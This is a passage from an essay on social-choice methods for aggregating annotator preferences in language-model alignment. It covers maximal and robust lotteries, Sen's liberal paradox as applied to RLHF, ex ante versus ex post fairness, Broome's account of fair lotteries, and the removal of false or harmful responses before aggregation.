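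The data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but in inverse proportion to the smallest group's share of people. Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training and separate ratings to measure welfare. The average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08 with their method and 1.28 with NLHF. Some advantage was likely because NLHF had to give everyone the same lottery.

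### Lotteries that depend on who is in the sample

When everyone must get the same lottery, the mix of annotators matters a lot. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues study this for leaderboards, where the options are whole language models, in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026). In their example, English speakers prefer model 1 to model 2, and both to model 3. Spanish speakers agree except that they prefer model 3 to model 1, so their preferences form a cycle. In both groups, the winner of each pair gets 80% of the votes, a normalised margin of 0.6.

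With these numbers, the maximal lottery changes abruptly when English speakers become a majority. The table's last column shows the lowest win rate against any opponent in either group.

| Lottery | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Lowest win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximal, 49% English | 0.495 | 0.010 | 0.495 | 35% |
| Maximal, 51% English | 1 | 0 | 0 | 20% |
| Robust | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0 | 40% |

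Khalaf and colleagues propose robust lotteries, which maximize the lowest win rate. Developers choose a number ρ between 0 and 1, the share of the population that might shift from one group to another. At ρ = 0, the robust lottery is the ordinary maximal lottery. At ρ = 1, as in the last row, it protects against every possible mix of the groups. Developers can compute the lottery efficiently with linear programming and add other constraints, such as a limit on cost.

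They tested the method on 37,109 votes from LMArena, a public website where users compare two models' answers to their own prompts. The votes date from April to July 2025 and cover 23 models, with prompts in English, Polish, Russian and Chinese. The maximal lottery always chose Gemini 2.5 Pro. The fully robust lottery divided its probability among four models. It raised the win rate in the language group with the lowest one and modestly lowered it in the groups that had done best. The gap between win rates on the training votes and on held-out votes fell from about 6% to 2%. Robust lotteries also raised the lowest group's win rate on HUMAINE, a dataset that records annotators' ethnic group.

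Khalaf and colleagues also measured how often two randomly chosen language groups preferred different models in a pair. For the five most disputed of about 250 pairs, this happened 42% to 47% of the time. These figures are weak evidence that the groups' tastes differ, partly because the researchers selected the pairs for disagreement. The most disputed pair also had only 54 English, 17 Polish, 10 Russian and 5 Chinese votes, so a group's majority could easily change by chance. The results on held-out votes are more convincing.

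Population consistency is one of the properties that single out maximal lotteries, but robust lotteries lack it when there are three or more options. Two populations that would each choose the same lottery may choose a different one when combined. Robust lotteries still have some protection against near-copies, since adding a weaker version of a model does not change the total probability of that model and its copies.

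The result also depends on how developers define the groups and on ρ. If they treat the three groups in the running example as separate populations and set ρ to 1, the robust lottery returns each response a third of the time. These probabilities would be the same if the group of 25 had only one member.

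## Individual rights and the fairness of a random answer

The rules compared so far give every annotator a say on every pair of responses. Some choices, however, seem to belong to one person. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, Sen (1970) gives the example of someone who wants pink walls at home and should be free to have them, even if most of the community would prefer white. Sen proved that even a little freedom of this kind can conflict with respecting unanimous preferences, and Mishra applied the result to RLHF.

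### Sen's theorem and Mishra's example

The theorem concerns rules that look at a profile and choose one or more options. It places three conditions on them.

- Unrestricted domain: the rule chooses something for every possible profile.
- Pareto optimality: if everyone prefers x to y, the rule does not choose y.
- Minimal liberalism: at least two people each have a protected pair of options. If the person who owns a pair prefers x to y, the rule does not choose y.

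No rule satisfies all three conditions. Arrow's theorem does not apply to rules that only choose a lottery, but developers cannot avoid Sen's theorem in the same way, because it is about choices and assumes neither transitivity nor IIA.

In Mishra's example, a model can give one of three responses about a political party. Response 1 calls the party fascist, response 2 denies this, and response 3 says the party's agenda is too complicated for either label. Two annotators, here called Ann and Ben, rank the responses from best to worst. Ann's ranking is 3, 1, 2, and Ben's is 2, 3, 1. Mishra presents this as a contradiction, but nothing rules out response 2. The contradiction does arise if Ben's ranking is 1, 2, 3, which gives the example the same pattern as Sen's original.

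| Requirement | Ben ranks 2, 3, 1 | Ben ranks 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ann decides between 1 and 3 | Excludes 1 | Excludes 1 |
| Ben decides between 2 and 3 | Excludes 3 | Excludes 3 |
| Pareto optimality | Excludes 1, since both prefer 3 | Excludes 2, since both prefer 1 |
| What remains | Response 2 | Nothing |

(Mishra lets Ben's preference decide both pairs. This makes no difference with the printed rankings, because Ann and Ben both prefer 3 to 1, but minimal liberalism requires that two people have rights.)

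Even after this repair, it is hard to see why Ann or Ben should have a right here, because the choice is not private to anyone if every user may receive the same statement about a party. Sen's own example, covered in Stanford's textbook chapter, is about who reads a controversial book. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it than let Lewd read it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, but would rather read it than have nobody read it. Each has a right to decide whether to read the book themselves. Prude's right excludes "Prude reads it", Lewd's right excludes "nobody reads it", and both prefer "Prude reads it" to "Lewd reads it".

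The theorem therefore applies best to language models when the options specify what each user receives, for example whether a model writes a violent story for Ann, for Ben or for neither. The theorem shows that every rule fails for some profile, but for many profiles, including the one Mishra printed, some response meets all the conditions. Mishra's conclusion that any model trained with RLHF will be misaligned with every user in some respect is therefore too strong.

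### Why a lottery does not remove the conflict

With the repaired rankings, the three requirements forbid responses 1, 2 and 3. If a forbidden response must have probability zero, no lottery meets all three requirements, because the probabilities of the three responses must add up to 1.

This happens with any set of outright prohibitions. A lottery obeys them all only if every response it might return does, and then developers could return any one of those responses without a lottery. *Randomized Online Fair Division* (2026) proves a similar result for algorithms that hand out goods as they arrive. If a randomised algorithm guarantees a level of fairness in every possible outcome, some algorithm without randomness guarantees it too. *Respect for experts vs. respect for unanimity* (Herzberg, 2017) proves that Sen's conflict also appears when a group combines people's probability judgements,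 though that is a different problem from choosing a lottery.

The three requirements form a cycle, like the majorities in the running example. A maximal lottery can handle a majority cycle because losing a majority vote does not forbid a response. So we could try treating rights less strictly too, by letting them limit probabilities.

Suppose Ann's right requires only that response 3 be at least as likely as response 1, and Ben's only that 2 be at least as likely as 3. Both prefer 1 to 2, so if we weaken Pareto optimality in the same way, 1 must be at least as likely as 2. Only returning each response a third of the time satisfies all three requirements. But Ann and Ben would both gain if the model returned 1 whenever it now returns 2, however strong or weak their preferences are. If we keep the original Pareto condition, response 2 must have probability zero, and then so must 3 and 1, which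 is impossible because the model has to return one of them.

Another option is to cap the probability of a response that someone has a right to refuse. Suppose Ann's right caps the probability of response 1 at a, and Ben's caps the probability of response 3 at b. Pareto optimality still excludes response 2, so a lottery can satisfy it and both rights only if a + b is at least 1. If the two caps are equal, each must be at least one half. Mishra's example of a private preference is a student who does not want to encounter racist language in a classroom chatbot. A right that allowed such language in half of all conversations would be of little use to that student.

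### Weaker rights and separate settings

Developers could instead let people waive a right when using it would backfire, an idea Allan Gibbard proposed in 1974. If Ann and Ben both use their rights, only response 2 is left, which is Ann's last choice. Both of them prefer response 1 to 2, so Ann would do better to waive the right to exclude 1. The model then returns 1, which meets all the remaining requirements. However, Ann has to know Ben's ranking to see that the waiver is worthwhile, and she ends up with the response that the right was meant to prevent.

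Sen drew a different lesson, that liberal values conflict with the Pareto principle. If we keep both rights and drop Pareto optimality, the model returns 2, although both annotators prefer 1. This may be acceptable if their agreement depends on what Stanford's chapter calls nosy preferences, or preferences about what other people receive. In the book example, Prude and Lewd agree only because each cares about what the other reads. But developers can't ignore all nosy preferences. One of the chapter's examples is not wanting other people to see instructions for building a bomb, and most people would want a model to respect that preference.

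Mishra recommends a third way: building separate models for particular groups or tasks. A single model can also adapt to each user. Halpern and colleagues describe methods that estimate what a user wants from a handful of that user's preferences, by assuming that everyone's tastes are combinations of the same few components. If users care only about their own responses, each can have their favourite. No other arrangement is better for anyone, so individual rights are then compatible with Pareto optimality.

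Personal settings do not help when users have nosy preferences. The settings may even create the problem, because once a model can write the story for Ann and not for Ben, people can disagree about who should get it. Halpern and colleagues also mention a worry that personalisation narrows what people read and reinforces their existing views, which has led some researchers to call for limits on it. Personalisation also requires the developer to collect information about each user.

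### Before and after the draw

If everyone must get the same lottery, the next question is whether a random answer is fair. *Ex-ante versus Ex-post* (2026) explains the two standards economists use. Ex ante fairness is judged before the draw and depends on people's expected utilities, while ex post fairness must hold for whichever outcome is drawn.

Suppose again that first, second and third choices in the running example are worth 1, 0.5 and 0. The table gives each group's expected utility before the draw.

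| Lottery | The 40 (A, B, C) | The 35 (B, C, A) | The 25 (C, A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| B for certain | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Maximal lottery | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| A third each | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If we judge a lottery by its worst-off group before the draw, the even lottery is best. If we judge by the worst-off group after the draw, no lottery over A, B and C is better than any other, because some group always gets its last choice and a utility of 0. A response D that everyone ranked second would give every group 0.5 both before and after the draw.

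The two standards can conflict sharply. *Fair Division of Lotteries* (2026) compares two ways of dividing uncertain prizes. Under the first, nobody envied anyone else's prospects before the draw, but the chance that nobody would feel envy afterwards was only 0.0099. The second was unfair beforehand but left nobody envious afterwards with probability 0.99. The second kind of case can arise when one of two people gets the only ticket in a lottery that pays out 1% of the time. The other person has reason to complain before the draw, but 99% of the time neither wins anything, so there is no prize to envy.

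The distinction doesn't matter for total utility, because the expected total is the same whether we add up people's expected utilities before the draw or average the totals over its possible results. Anyone who cares only about the total therefore has no reason to prefer a fair draw to picking a winner directly.

### Diamond's objection and Harsanyi's reply

The economist Peter Diamond used this fact against Harsanyi's theorem in 1967. Epstein and Segal (1992) restate his example in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*. A government must give an indivisible good to one of two people who have the same interest in it. It can choose one of them outright or toss a coin. The independence axiom, which Harsanyi assumed for the group's preferences, requires the government to be indifferent between these options. Since it does not matter who gets the good, moving half the chance from one person to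 the other changes nothing. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives both people a chance.

*Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) restates the example as a choice between two policies, which is closer to choosing a model's responses. Suppose 50 annotators want response X and 50 want Y, equally strongly. Total utility is the same whether the model always returns X or returns each half the time. The maximal lotteries rule doesn't favor a draw either, since every lottery over X and Y is maximal when annotators split evenly. Brandl and Brandt's convexity condition also makes the group indifferent between X, Y and any mix of them. So under the theory behind maximal lotteries, a draw has no value in itself and is needed only when every single response loses to some other response.

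Epstein and Segal replace independence with two other axioms, both of which apply when the group is indifferent between two lotteries. The first, which is weaker than independence, requires the group to be indifferent between a 70–30 mix of them and a 30–70 mix as well. The second contradicts independence. If some people prefer one of the two lotteries and some prefer the other, the group must strictly prefer an even mix to either. Together with Pareto and continuity conditions, these axioms make the group's welfare a quadratic function of people's expected utilities. One such function for two people is

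W = u₁ + u₂ + u₁u₂.

Giving the good to one person scores 1, and tossing a coin scores 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.25.

Harsanyi replied in 1975 that the axioms of rational choice apply to social decisions as well as to individual ones. According to Epstein and Segal, who disagree with him, Harsanyi also argued that giving artificial randomisation a moral role leads to very counterintuitive policies. The formula above shows one way this could happen. If holding the draw used up part of the good, leaving less for the two people, the group would still prefer the draw as long as the loss was below about 17%. It is debatable whether that is absurd or a reasonable sacrifice for fairness.

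Some philosophers defend Harsanyi by describing the outcomes more fully. They count losing a fair draw as a different outcome from being passed over, so the group can prefer the coin toss without violating any axiom. This defense makes the theory harder to apply to annotation, because a label comparing two texts does not record whether the annotator would mind how the model chose between them.

### Broome's account of fair lotteries

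Sharadin's *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents' Claims* explains the philosopher John Broome's theory that fairness requires satisfying people's claims to a good in proportion to how strong those claims are. If the good can't be divided, a weighted lottery is a substitute, with each person's chance of winning proportional to the strength of their claim.

Suppose that the model can return only A or B, that 65 of the 100 annotators prefer A and the other 35 prefer B, and that all 100 have equally strong claims to the response they want.

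| Method | Chance for each of the 65 | Chance for each of the 35 | Average number who get their preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority rule | 100% | 0% | 65 |
| Draw an annotator at random | 65% | 35% | 54.5 |
| Toss a coin | 50% | 50% | 50 |

Drawing an annotator gives everyone an equal chance of deciding, but only the coin toss gives everyone an equal chance of getting what they want, so on Broome's account equal claims seem to call for the coin toss. This does not mean that developers should use one. *Kamm on fairness* (Broome, 1998) argues that when we can save either five people or one, tossing a coin is the only fair method, but we should save the five anyway because the greater good outweighs fairness. The same reasoning could justify majority rule when a majority is large or has a lot at stake.

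Wintein and Heilmann argue that theories based on weighted lotteries either apply to few cases or face an objection raised by the philosopher Brad Hooker. They suggest using apportionment methods instead, which don't involve chance. Governments use these methods to turn vote shares into whole numbers of parliamentary seats.

Annotators' preferences are also probably not claims in Broome's sense. When two patients need the same kidney, each has a claim to it, but a hired annotator who will never read the model's answer has no obvious claim to a particular text. The users who receive the answers have a better case for such a claim.

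### One answer and a million answers

A coin toss settles Diamond's example fairly because two people want one thing. But each user of a language model gets a separate response, so the model can return A to one user and C to another. A random answer is therefore a second-best solution for developers who do not know what a user wants or should not act on it.

Someone who asks once sees only one answer. A user who wanted secular sympathy and got religious comfort may take little consolation from having had a 20% chance of something better, especially since users are not usually told that the answer was drawn at random. But users can ask again. Under the maximal lottery, someone who wants C has an 83% chance of seeing it at least once in five independent attempts.

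Over many users, the probability of each answer becomes roughly the share of users who get it. If a million people send the prompt, about 300,000 will get C, give or take a few hundred. *On the fair division of a random object* (2019) uses this kind of repetition to justify judging fairness by expected utilities. Suppose the million users have the same rankings as the annotators, in the same proportions.

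| Rule | Users who get their first choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| B for everyone | 350,000 | 400,000 | 250,000 |
| Maximal lottery | 345,000 | 310,000 | 345,000 |
| Random dictatorship | 345,000 | 327,500 | 327,500 |
| Each user's favourite | 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 |

The lotteries give fewer people their first choice than always returning B does, and more people their last. But they don't always give the same people their last choice. If the model always returns B, the same quarter of users get their last choice every time, even if they ask again. Under the maximal lottery, those users get B only 20% of the time. Halpern and colleagues make the related point that when a model samples from several policies, repeated use preserves diversity across the population. They think this is particularly valuable for creative work.

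Apportionment could produce the same shares without chance, for example by giving A to exactly five of every ten users, B to two and C to three. The developer would still need a way to decide which users get which response.

### Why C is more likely than B

Annotators prefer B to C by 75 to 25, the largest majority in the running example. Yet the maximal lottery returns C 30% of the time and B only 20%. The 75 who prefer B could reasonably ask the developers to swap these two probabilities. The swap would make all of them better off, whatever their utilities.

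One reply is that the other 25 would each lose more than each of the 75 would gain. The 25 rank C first and B last, so the swap replaces some of their best outcomes with their worst, while the 75 rank B only one place above C. If annotators have pairwise-comparison preferences, each of the 75 gains 0.05 from the swap and each of the 25 loses 0.15, so the total gain and the total loss are both 3.75. But this equality depends on how we extend the rankings to lotteries. With utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0, the 75 still gain 3.75 in total, while the 25 lose only 2.5.

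A better defence is stability. After the swap, always returning A would beat the lottery by an expected margin of 5. A majority prefers A to B, so the lottery must return C, which beats A, often enough to offset this.

That is a reason for the group to accept the lottery, but it does not make the lottery fair in Broome's sense. C's probability depends on the margin between A and B, which does not measure the strength of anyone's claim to C. B has more first choices than C (35 to 25), a higher Borda score (110 to 85) and more annotators who rank it first or second (75 to 60). A lottery weighted by any of these numbers would make B more likely than C. Developers who want chances to reflect claims need a different rule, such as random dictatorship.

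### When responses differ in truth or harm

The case for a random answer is strongest when annotators disagree only about taste. If one response is correct, a disagreement means that some annotators are wrong, and they have no right to have a false answer returned. Suppose each of 101 annotators independently has a 60% chance of recognising the correct response out of two. Returning a randomly drawn annotator's choice gives users the correct response 60% of the time, while following the majority gives it about 98% of the time. Conitzer and colleagues cite research on voting as a way to settle questions of fact, in which diverse opinions help because somebody is likely to notice what others missed. But if annotators tend to make the same mistake, the majority can be wrong, so developers would do better to check the facts directly.

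Controversial questions are harder because they often mix facts with values. Choosing randomly between one-sided answers would balance what they leave out across users, but each user would still read only one side. Conitzer and colleagues also mention rules that select several answers, and a model could list those answers in a single response.

Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, proposes looking for one answer that people on every side accept as fairly including their perspective. Developers would survey each side and, among the answers that all sides approve of equally, choose the one with the highest approval. They would choose an answer that 65% of each side approved of over one that 90% of one side and 40% of the other approved of. Stray calls this a default for when nobody has more specific knowledge, and admits that it won't always give an ideal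 result. Unlike a lottery, this method treats the two sides equally in every conversation. It requires that such an answer exist, which is more likely for a summary of a debate than for a yes-or-no question.

Broome's argument about saving the five applies more strongly when a response could cause serious harm. Suppose 90 annotators want a model to tell a user with chest pain to call an ambulance, and ten want it to recommend waiting until morning. Under random dictatorship, the model would tell 100,000 of every million such users to wait. Even if the ten annotators had some claim to a share of the answers, the danger to those users would outweigh it. Very small probabilities matter too, since a response with a probability of 0.01% would still reach about 100 of every million users.

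Developers should therefore remove harmful and false responses before they aggregate preferences over the rest. Removing responses can change the probabilities of the others substantially, as withdrawing C did in the running example.

Someone also has to decide which responses to remove, and developers may want to leave this to experts. Herzberg notes that the rights in Sen's theorem can be experts' rights to have their competence respected. If a doctor has the final say on one pair of responses and a lawyer on another, their decisions, together with a unanimous preference, can exclude every response, just as Ann's and Ben's rights did.
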